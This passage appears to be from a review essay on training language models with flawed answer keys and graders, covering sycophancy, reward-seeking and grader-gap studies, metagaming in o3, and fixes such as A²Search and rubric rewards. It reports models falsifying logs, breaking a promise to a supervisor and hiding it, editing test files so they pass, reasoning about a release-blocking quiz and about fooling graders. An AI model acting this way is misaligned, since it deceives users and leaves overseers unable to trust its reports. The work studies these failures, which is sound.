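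The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the figure ranged from about zero with the weakest supervisors to more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. When predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

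The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of the questions and its student agrees with it on 80%, the two must share errors on at least 10%. Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to memorise them.

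Copying also increased with training. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping at the peak would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but a developer can't find the peak without true labels. Several passes through the same key give a model more chances to learn the key's errors.

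Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the training objective that increased the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share of the gap recovered on language questions rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method helped little, or did harm, when the two models were similar in size. It also assumes that the student is usually right when its predictions contradict the labels, which is doubtful if the student learned the same misconception in earlier training.

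These results may be too optimistic for answer keys that people write. Burns and colleagues point out that a language model may have learned little that would help it imitate a smaller model, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour very well. A model trained on millions of explanations, including wrong ones, may predict a textbook author's mistakes much more easily than a small network's.

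### Judges that a response can persuade

The false labels for the triangle, the sums and the language questions were all fixed before training, so a more convincing response would not have earned a higher reward. By contrast, research on sycophancy, which means saying what a judge seems to favor at the expense of truth, mostly concerns people or reward models that read the whole response and can be influenced by it.

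In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) chose 15 famous poems and confirmed that each of five AI assistants could name the poets. They then asked the assistants to analyse the poems, but named the wrong poet in each request. The assistants often repeated the wrong name without correcting it. Since they could name the right poet when asked, the error didn't come from a false belief about the poem. The test differs from training with a wrong answer key because the request contained the mistake, whereas a model facing a wrong key would have to guess or remember it.

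To see whether people favour such behaviour, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. They used a language model to describe each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. People also tended to prefer more truthful responses, and no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

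They also wrote responses to 266 misconceptions and scored them with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The reward model scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false response, but on the hardest misconceptions the false response scored higher 45% of the time. Bare corrections are less informative, so the 95% figure probably reflects a preference for fuller answers as well as for agreement. The 45% figure is better evidence that the reward model couldn't distinguish true responses from false ones.

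Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against this reward model, but choosing the response it scored highest out of several reduced others. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. Much of it was present after the models had learned from general text and example responses, and training on human preferences often changed it little. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined three preference datasets and found that people favoured agreement only slightly on average, often most strongly where agreeing was appropriate. Someone testing a model on wrong keys should therefore also test it before reinforcement learning, or they may blame the key for a habit the model already had.

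### Convincing without being correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. The training made the models better at convincing human judges that their work was correct, without making the work more correct.

In 2025, other researchers inspected the code and reran part of the story experiment. They found that the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it couldn't check which answer was right. The model in training received only the beginning of each story, which in about 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It learned to choose the same letter almost every time and argue for it.

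The researchers gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference. Even with the shortened stories, the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, which suggests that the choice of model or instructions also contributed to the original result.

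Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because human judges often don't have time to read long sources. That is reasonable to study, but the experiment shows what happens when neither the judge nor the model can find the answer. It provides little evidence about training in which the model could get more reward by being right. The reanalysis didn't repeat the human judgements, and it tested only one of the two reward models used for the stories.

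It didn't rerun the programming experiment either, which is the part most relevant to answer keys. In that experiment, the reward depended on a fixed set of tests, the two easiest for each problem, and people read the programs only afterwards. Incomplete tests could therefore have led to code that misled readers, even though the readers had no influence on the reward. But the software had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to check.

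### What carries over to a fixed key

Those findings about human judges don't apply directly to a checker that reads only the final answer, because it doesn't reward flattery or a persuasive style. They are relevant if the checker is a language model that reads the whole response. The poem experiment applies more directly, because it shows that a model can have the right answer available and still state a false one.

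The pattern of the errors probably matters more than whether the judge is a person or a key. A judge who likes agreement makes the same kind of error on thousands of topics, so a model can earn extra reward on all of them by learning to agree. A mislabelled triangle is an isolated error, and a model can learn the false answer only by memorising it. Keys written by people who share a misconception are more like the first case, because a model that learns the misconception, or learns to anticipate it, will earn more reward on new questions too. A fair test on wrong keys should therefore include shared misconceptions as well as isolated errors. If every error in the test is a typing mistake, the tester is likely to find memorisation, even in a model that predicts its examiners' misconceptions well.

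## Measuring whether answers follow beliefs about the grader

Altered questions can expose a model that predicts its examiner only if the tester already knows what mistake the examiner would make. A more general test changes what the model believes about its grader and checks whether its answers change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so a model that answers "Switzerland" out of habit doesn't count.

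### Why reading the reasoning is not enough

A model's written reasoning sometimes seems to show that its answer follows its belief about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, describes a request for a random odd number, followed by a stray block of data about a grader that rewards even numbers. A checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved partway through training) reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

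A model can follow a grader without mentioning it. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at one in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came with no written reasoning about a grader.

A model can also mention a grader and then go against its preference. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 read that a grader and the users preferred different coding styles, decided that this was a test, and wrote in the users' style. Another model chose the users' style because it expected graders to reward that choice, and GPT-5.5 may have had the same motive.

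### Reasoning about grading while o3 was in training

The written reasoning is still useful for seeing how often a model thinks about grading. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model has been given, such as hidden tests that nobody has mentioned.

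On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of samples in which o3 suggested that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no such tests. On ability tests, that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in general increased on both kinds of test.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the checkpoint at the end of this training with the o3 that OpenAI released after further training, including safety training:

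| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming in released o3 | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions in released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An impossible coding task that the model might falsely claim to have finished | 62.1% | 58.3% | not reported | not reported |
| A quiz on which a high score would stop the model's release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| A log of readings above the permitted limit, which the model might falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

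On the log task, metagaming rose steadily during reinforcement learning while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant, so the increase didn't come from longer reasoning giving the model more chances to mention a grader. Incentives also made a difference on the quiz, where several measures of test awareness rose during training when a high score would block the model's release, but not when a low score would.

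On the log task, the rate of reasoning about grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the falsified logs almost disappeared as well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning this way or learned to keep it out of its written text. Reasoning about grading also doesn't predict what a model will do. In a test where the model could lie to a safety board about its own answers to a survey, it reasoned more and more about oversight and reward as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up about where it had started.

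Even counting such reasoning is hard, because o3 increasingly used words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it. The researchers found these terms only by reading extensively. In samples of ordinary use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's coding tool and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader and compare what the copies do, so they don't have to interpret the model's reasoning.

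The measurement uses three choices in Python that have no correct answer. A programmer can build a list in a single expression, called a list comprehension, or add the items one at a time in a loop. The other two choices are between single and double quotation marks, and between two ways of handling errors. A model that switches from loops to comprehensions hasn't become better or worse at the task.

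Next, a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and internal memos, set in a world where the grader rewards comprehensions. The researchers train the model under test on these documents the same way language models first learn from text. The documents describe only what the grader rewards. If they also described AI models writing comprehensions, the model under test might just imitate those models.

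Early experiments changed the belief about only one party at a time, and this didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law preferred comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that wants to help users might infer that they like whatever the grader likes.

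The researchers therefore added a rival party whose preference conflicted with the grader's. They trained one copy of the model on documents saying that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. Each copy got about 4,600 documents on each party, or roughly 20 million tokens in total. In other pairs of copies, the rival was OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The law served as a control because there is little reason for it to affect how a model codes.

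### Calculating the grader gap

Both copies then do the same coding tasks, which make no mention of the documents. The grader gap is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them and the rival prefers loops − rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards loops and the rival prefers comprehensions.

With invented rates, and users as the rival, four models might look like this:

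| Model | Comprehensions in first copy | Comprehensions in second copy | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the grader | 70% | 30% | +40 points |
| Leans towards users | 30% | 70% | −40 points |
| Unaffected by either | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Leans towards the grader, but likes comprehensions anyway | 98% | 90% | +8 points |

A gap of zero can also mean that the grader and the users influence the model equally, so it doesn't prove that the grader has no influence.

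The last model's gap is small partly because its rate can't exceed 100%. Højmark and colleagues therefore usually convert each rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), before subtracting. The first model's gap becomes ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.3/0.7) = 1.69. The last model's becomes ln(0.98/0.02) − ln(0.90/0.10), which is also 1.69, so the two models are equally sensitive to the grader on this scale.

### The gap during o3's training

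The team measured four checkpoints from the same part of o3's training, again without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over all tasks, the gap between the grader and each rival grew from the earliest to the latest checkpoints (estimated probability above 99.9% in each case). Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, although the one between users and European law probably also grew (98%). Training seems to have made the model more responsive to its grader in particular, rather than to every authority it had read about.

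The result was less consistent on individual tasks. The gap clearly grew on short Python problems. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap against users had grown was only 17%. On a set of longer programming exercises, the probability that the gap had grown was between 60% and 81% for the three rivals. The researchers don't know why. The model may have been less likely to recall the documents during those tasks, or the tasks may bring out less reward-seeking.

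### When honesty depends on the grader

Quotation marks matter little, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave the models a coding task that required a certain editing tool. To get the access they needed, the models first had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

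| Checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. It largely stopped lying once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. On a second test, about falsifying reports, the late checkpoint again had a much larger gap than the early one.

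In one transcript, the model writes in its reasoning that the leadership treats any broken promise as a failure, but that the grader's tests will fail if it stops. It then makes the promise and breaks it without telling the user. The researchers say they picked such transcripts for illustration, so the rates are better evidence.

The model deceived its supervisor when it believed that doing so would earn reward. This is closer to learning to state something false than to losing correct alternatives, but it doesn't show that the model would give a false answer to a factual question for the same reason. The documents also described situations much like the test, which probably made them easier for the model to recall.

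### Models whose preferences the researchers knew

To test whether the grader gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python problems, the method always identified the favoured party. With comprehensions as the test, for example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points over users.

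On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers note that the original model already favoured the grader and that this version had learned its role least well. Its gap still moved towards users compared with the original's. The method therefore seems better at comparing a model before and after training than at finding which party it favours overall.

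They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with flawed tests. The models had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. For gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

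The models that cheated also adopted whichever coding style they believed the grader liked, and the documents never mentioned editing tests. This suggests that the models had become reward-seeking. Cheating alone wouldn't show that, because a model can learn one trick, such as marking hard tests to be skipped, without learning to do whatever graders reward.

In this case, training with a faulty grader coincided with a larger grader gap. But the faulty tests accepted wrong work, whereas an incomplete key rejects correct work. The trained models were also compared with the models before this training, so similar training with tests that the models couldn't edit might have raised the gap too.

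### What Anthropic found in Claude

In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes similar reasoning in a model doing ordinary office tasks. The instructions didn't mention grading, but there were hints that no real user was involved, such as a bare computer with only one usable program. In one task, an early version of the model had to select website visits that had met a goal called "Demo Request". It reasoned that it could identify the goal by either name or number, considered whether the choice mattered "for the grader", and chose the name, which it thought was easier to defend and to read.

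This is very similar to the border question, because the model had two correct answers and tried to predict which one an examiner would accept. The answer it chose was still correct, and a reader might also have preferred the name.

In a more worrying case, the user wanted an online lesson to go live automatically on a certain date, but the computer's clock was already past that date. A helpful assistant would point this out and ask what to do. The model instead guessed that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date, and considered how to satisfy a grader using that date. This concerns Anthropic because such reasoning implies that the model put appearing to succeed above succeeding. Anthropic saw these cases fairly early in training and found no clear ones in the finished model, which also behaved better overall than its predecessors.

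Opus 4.8 also showed signs of thinking about graders without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite the model's system card, which reports that a monitor of its internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In some of these episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

Anthropic examined this in more detail for the June 2026 system card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity at one token into a short text description. Anthropic applied it to 50 random tokens from each coding transcript and had Claude judge the descriptions. Usually they suggested only that the model expected to be graded, but some suggested it was considering how a grader would interpret its actions.

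Both kinds of awareness were more common in tasks where Anthropic thought the model had more opportunity to exploit a language-model grader, and in those tasks both increased during training. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer cases. Because the descriptions can be wrong, Anthropic also compared the model's activity with its activity on short prompts about being graded. The two measures broadly agreed, though a third technique found nothing.

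Anthropic tested whether a model's awareness of a grader affects its behaviour by weakening the internal pattern associated with that awareness. The model then became less likely to flag small decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, so part of what it had learned depended on representing a grader. Weakening the pattern mostly changed how the model presented its work, and its solutions to the coding problems stayed much the same.

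Anthropic did this work on a different version of the model from the one it released, and warns that results for the released model could differ. The rewards in these tasks also came from language models that judged the whole response, not from a stored answer.

### Disputes over the evidence

Some critics doubt that metagaming is a meaningful category. Any capable reader of an odd request will wonder who wrote it and why. Whether that counts as stepping outside the scenario depends on the researcher's definition, which the model can't determine. Even careful reasoning about how to avoid metagaming might count.

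The borderline cases are a real problem, because classifying them differently would change the rates in the table of o3's tests. But some cases are clear, such as reasoning about whether hidden tests will detect the model's way around a rule. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also say that metagaming isn't harmful in itself. The grader gap mostly avoids the dispute, because it depends on the code a model writes, not on how anyone classifies its reasoning.

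One problem with training on documents is that the model might realise someone planted the information. Højmark and colleagues scanned about 80,000 transcripts for signs of this and found one clear case, but a scan can detect only doubts that the model wrote down.

The documents about graders may also be easier to recall during a coding task than those about users. The o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader's preferences in their reasoning far more than anyone else's, and the late checkpoint did so more often than the early one. When the researchers kept only transcripts in which the model correctly recalled a preference and confused none, the grader gap still very probably grew. But this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's transcripts on each of the ten task sets the researchers had added to their original four.

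The experiments haven't yet compared the grader with a rival that is just as closely tied to coding, such as the official Python style guide. If the model favoured the style guide as much as the grader, the larger gap might only reflect a growing tendency to favour coding standards.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, stating the grader's and the rival's preferences in the prompt, and got a different result. Both o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the late one leaned no more than the early one, and often less. Højmark and colleagues reject this method for comparing checkpoints, partly because the late checkpoint was more likely to suspect a test and was generally worse at following instructions in a prompt. Those are good reasons, but they also cite the method's failure to show the increase they had expected, which shouldn't count against it. All of the evidence for a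 rising trend comes from one training run, and the researchers had to adjust the documents extensively before the document-based method worked reliably.

Another explanation of what reinforcement learning does to a model is that it leaves a collection of fixed habits that once earned reward. People who hold this view point to models that agree to drop an annoying habit and then continue it. They argue that a model trying to please anyone, whether user or grader, would adapt. The grader gap is evidence against habits as the whole explanation, because both copies start with the same habits and differ only in what they have read.

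Another explanation is that the model learns to adopt different personas in different settings. It acts as a test-taker who wants marks when a task looks like its training, and as a helpful assistant in conversation. The grader gap is much weaker evidence against this explanation, because documents about graders followed by a coding task might bring out the test-taker. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may show in only some settings.

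Anthropic's results partly fit the persona account. The company found little grader awareness when its own staff used the model for coding. But when it rewrote training tasks to look more like real use, the habits of presentation became less common while grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the setting must affect those habits too. If the persona account is right, a model trained on a narrow answer key might guess what the examiner wants in a quiz but still give a traveller a full answer about the countries between France and Germany. Repeating the grader-gap test in ordinary conversation would help show whether this happens.

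### The missing comparison

None of these studies isolates incomplete keys as the cause. The o3 checkpoints differ in how much reinforcement learning they received, and the researchers didn't vary which correct answers the grader accepted. More training might make a model attend to its grader even if every key were complete. If reward favours predicting the examiner, as argued earlier, there is reason to expect a narrow key to make this worse, but that effect still needs to be measured.

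A researcher could do so by training copies of one model on the same few thousand questions, each with several correct answers, under four different graders:

| Grader | What it accepts | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Full key | Every correct answer | Shows what reinforcement learning does by itself |
| Full key with random rejections | Every correct answer, minus a random share | Rejects as many correct answers as a narrow key, but with no pattern |
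| Narrow key, drawn by lot | One correct answer, chosen at random | Omits answers, but follows no author's habits |
| Narrow key, written by people | The one answer that a person stored | Omits answers in a way that a model can learn to predict |

The model should see each question only once or twice, or it may memorise the stored answers instead of learning which answers key-writers tend to choose. Training should run for the same number of steps with each of the four graders.

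The researcher would then measure the grader gap using a choice that the training didn't involve. In one set of documents, the grader might reward official names such as "the Swiss Confederation" while users prefer everyday ones such as "Switzerland". The other set would reverse this. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Model | Grader gap |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10 points |
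| Full key | 22 points |
| Full key with random rejections | 23 points |
| Narrow key, drawn by lot | 25 points |
| Narrow key, written by people | 40 points |

Here reinforcement learning with a complete key adds 12 points to the gap. The human-written key adds another 18. Most of that further increase comes from its predictable choices, since the randomly drawn key omits just as many answers. If all four trained models instead had a gap of about 22 points, completing the key would not make a model less reward-seeking, though it could still preserve correct answers such as "Belgium".

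Both names for Switzerland are correct, so this gap doesn't measure whether a model would give false answers to match the grader's key. A model might use the key's name for a country and still not make a false claim, such as that Austria borders France. To test for false answers, the researcher needs another pair of document sets. In one, the grader's key contains common misconceptions and users want the truth, and in the other, the key contains the truth and users want the misconceptions. The gap is then the difference in how often the two copies of the model state the misconceptions.

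With three training runs for each grader, this design needs 12 trained models. The document tests need four copies of each of these models and of the starting model, or 52 in all. Højmark and colleagues trained 144 copies for the coding-style tests on o3 alone. The starting model should be one the method has already worked on, such as gpt-oss-120b. With a much smaller model, a gap of zero might mean only that the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

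## Repairing the reward

A developer can repair a grader without knowing how much a narrow key teaches a model to guess which answers the grader will accept. The right repair depends on why the grader rejected a correct answer. For example, a better checker still won't credit "Belgium", and adding countries to the list won't remove "Austria".

### Equivalent answers and false reference answers

Correct answers that were rejected because they are written differently from the key are the easiest to recover. Stating the format in the question ("Give the country's usual English name") takes almost no effort, and a small second checker such as TinyV catches many of the rest. The benefit to training is usually modest. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers, but using it to supply the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

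Another approach keeps the faulty checker and corrects the training updates for its errors. Cai and colleagues send about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small model, estimate how many were correct, and adjust the updates accordingly. The correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2 when they made the checker reject certain formats, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

This correction failed on Zhu and Kang's false reference answers, even when they gave it the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found that only rechecking the answers worked for such keys. Repairs also need checking, because in one audit of programming tasks, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote wrongly rejected the known correct solution. Running every new test on that solution would expose this fault.

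### Searching for the missing answers

In *A²Search*, Zhang and colleagues automated the search for alternative answers. They gave five models access to a search engine and had each model answer 49,938 questions 16 times. This produced almost 4 million attempts, along with the Wikipedia passages that the models had retrieved.

Next, Zhang and colleagues discarded most of the attempts. They used a language model to remove answers that meant the same as the reference answer. If one of the five models never reached the reference answer in its 16 attempts at a question, they assumed it couldn't solve the question and dropped all 16. After they removed repeated answers, 208,829 attempts remained.

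Four other language models then judged whether the retrieved passages supported each answer. The researchers checked 100 accepted answers by hand for each possible voting rule:

| Votes required | Attempts accepted | Accepted answers that people also judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 56,986 | 64% |
| 2 of 4 | 36,096 | 79% |
| 3 of 4 | 19,529 | 96% |
| 4 of 4 | 9,655 | 99% |

An attempt needed at least three of the four votes to be accepted. If the samples are representative, about 780 of the accepted attempts contain a wrong answer. Requiring all four votes would have removed nearly 700 of these, but also about 9,200 valid ones. Finally, a language model merged different names for the same answer. In total, 19% of the questions gained at least one alternative answer.

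The procedure relies on the old key more than is ideal. If a model answered the border question with "Belgium" all 16 times, the procedure would treat it as incompetent and discard its attempts. This rule removed 27.4% of the sets of 16 attempts. In another 34.9%, every attempt matched the reference answer, so there was nothing to add. The five models had also been trained on single-answer keys, so they may already have stopped giving some alternatives.

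The search also never deletes an entry, so a developer should correct false reference answers before searching for alternatives.

### Rewarding a list of answers

With a fuller key, the grader can reward the model for giving any one answer in the key or for giving all of them. Zhang and colleagues reward lists of answers, again using the F1 score but counting whole answers instead of words. Here F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's answers that are in the key, and recall, the share of the key's answers that the model gave.

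A response in the wrong format earns 0, and one in the right format with no correct answer earns 0.1. Any other response earns

reward = 1 − α(1 − F1).

The setting α controls how much an imperfect list costs, and Zhang and colleagues used 0.4. Naming one of the three countries gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so F1 is 0.5 and the reward is 0.8. Naming all three gives 1 for both. The same reward behaves differently if the key still lists only Switzerland:

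| Model's answer | F1, all three in key | Reward, all three in key | Reward, Switzerland only in key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Belgium | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Switzerland, Belgium | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| All three and Austria | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Austria | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With the full key, a list of all three countries plus Austria earns more than a list of two correct countries. A model that is unsure about a fourth country may therefore earn more by including it. A developer who cares more about false statements than omissions should deduct more for each wrong answer.

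The setting α also affects whether guessing the author's choice increases the reward. Suppose again that authors store Switzerland 60% of the time, Belgium 30% and Luxembourg 10%. Answering only "Switzerland" scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 on average, whatever α is. Listing all three scores 1 − α/2, which is 0.80 when α is 0.4 but only 0.60 when α is 0.8. At the higher setting, the model therefore does better by giving only the answer that authors store most often. If α is too low, however, the model can score well despite listing many wrong answers. Ten guesses with one correct answer still score 0.84 when α is 0.2.

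Zhang and colleagues saw both problems in training. With α at 0.8, the model soon gave nearly one answer per question, and with α at 0.2, its lists of answers kept growing.

They compared their model with one trained on the same questions but with only the original reference answers. On four sets of multi-step questions, 7-billion-parameter models averaged an F1 of 48.4% when trained with the extended key and 44.4% with the original. For 3-billion-parameter models, the averages were 43.1% and 35.8%. Most of those test questions still have only one stored answer, so AmbigQA, where people have added the alternatives, is a better test. On AmbigQA, the larger model scored 48.1% when trained with the extended key and 44.6% with the original.

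The larger multi-answer model also gave 43.2% of AmbigQA's listed answers in one attempt. Its single-answer counterpart gave 38.4% in one attempt and only 39.8% in three, which suggests that it mostly repeated the same answers. But the smaller single-answer model improved from 32.8% to 38.6% with three attempts, about the same as its multi-answer counterpart's 38.2% in one. Only the multi-answer models' instructions included a format for several answers, so some of the gain may come from being allowed to list several.

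### A fixed number of answers, or one per interpretation

Puri and colleagues ask the model for a fixed number of different answers, usually three, and award a point for each one in the key. They tested this on medical cases with several plausible diagnoses. In 30 answers to the same case, a model trained this way gave about eight different diagnoses, while a model trained to give one answer at a time gave about four. The first model's sets also contained more correct diagnoses, but its first answer was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model. But on programming tasks, first-answer accuracy rose from 29% to 49%.

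Asking for three answers doesn't repair a key that omits correct ones, because the reward then penalises neither the missing correct answers nor false ones. If the key contains only Switzerland, "Switzerland, Belgium, Luxembourg" and "Switzerland, Austria, Brazil" each earn one point.

If the reward adds up correct answers, a model might also increase it by repeating one. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore removes duplicates before calculating the reward. For the border question, the program would need to count "Switzerland" and "the Swiss Confederation" as one answer.

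A question can have several correct answers because it has several meanings. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train a model to give each interpretation with its answer. For example, in a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers. A model trained this way could answer that the Netherlands borders France if the island of Saint Martin counts.

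The reward is recall when the key has several answers and precision when it has one. On questions about a conversation, the trained model found all the stored answers to 61.0% of the ambiguous questions, up from 45.5% before training. But on questions with one stored answer, only 40.7% of its answers matched the key, about the same as before training. For database queries, where a program could compare the results, the share that matched was 74.7%.

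This reward makes completing the key more urgent. If the border question has one stored answer, the program treats it as unambiguous, and a model that lists all three countries earns only 1/3.

### Changing the question

Changing the question may be easier than listing every answer. Adding "If several countries qualify, name the largest by area" makes Switzerland the only correct answer. Like a condition about EU membership, this tests a second fact, but the rule appears in the question, so a model that follows it doesn't have to guess which answer the author preferred.

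A multiple-choice version with Switzerland, Austria, Italy and Spain also has only one correct answer, but the model can find it by elimination, without having to think of a country itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead converts multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. It removes the options only if a model judges that the question still makes sense and has a unique answer, so the border question would have to stay multiple-choice. In one of the paper's datasets of questions about images, this reduced the share of multiple-choice questions from 31.8% to 8.8%.

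*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turns requests for essays and advice into multiple-choice questions. The model sees a request and two responses, and earns a point for picking the one that the dataset marks as better. Across seven tests of open-ended tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model trained mainly on such questions scored 3.29 points higher on average than one trained with a reward model.

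Training the model only to choose between responses made its own responses very short, so the researchers added a small amount of training with a reward model. They therefore didn't avoid learned rewards entirely. The method also rewards the model for predicting which response somebody preferred. If the two responses were "Switzerland" and "Belgium", one would still have to be labeled worse, even if both were correct. Pairing a true answer with a false one avoids this problem.

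A developer can also drop every question that has several answers. This safely avoids suppressing "Belgium" on the border question, since a question outside the training set produces no updates. But in *A²Search* it would remove about 9,500 questions. The model would never earn a reward for noticing that a question has several answers, and it would get no practice on whole kinds of work, such as writing or suggesting possible diagnoses. Zhang, Ding and colleagues cite OpenAI figures in which writing makes up about a quarter of chatbot use.

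### Rubrics and the price of looser grading

A rubric lists what a good answer must do. With the criterion "names a sovereign state that borders both France and Germany in Europe", a judge can accept Belgium even if nobody listed it, as long as the judge correctly identifies Belgium as bordering both countries. The criterion "names Switzerland" would still reject Belgium, as the narrow answer key does.

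Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, trained the open model Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Each conversation has 11 criteria on average, and a language model checked responses against them one at a time. Training raised Qwen3-32B's score on the hardest conversations from 0.147 to 0.446, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Grading took 70–80% of the time in each training step. In a second version, Qwen3-32B graded its own responses and reached 0.500, but its writing became less concise and less clear.

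The scores depended heavily on which model did the grading. The untrained model scored 0.147 when GPT-4.1 graded it, 0.250 when the open model Kimi-K2-Instruct did, and 0.288 when it graded itself. Ye and colleagues attribute the higher scores to errors by weaker graders.

In measurements collected by Gupta and Joshi, one weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria when checked against a panel of stronger models. During training against a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were unmet grew from 39% to 65%. This share did not grow with stronger judges, but they don't correct a badly written rubric.

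Some judges even accept responses with no content. When researchers submitted single symbols or stock opening phrases as answers, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. In one set of experiments, training a judge on known tricks reduced the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42. A new search still found tricks that the retrained judges accepted 8.75–31% of the time.

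Yu and colleagues limit these errors by using a judge only for criteria that a program can't check. For the others, a language model extracts a value from the response, such as a date, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy it. With three training sets, the method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than ordinary RLVR. For the border question, a program could compare the extracted country with a list of neighbours, which would accept Belgium without relying on a judge's knowledge of geography.

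### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

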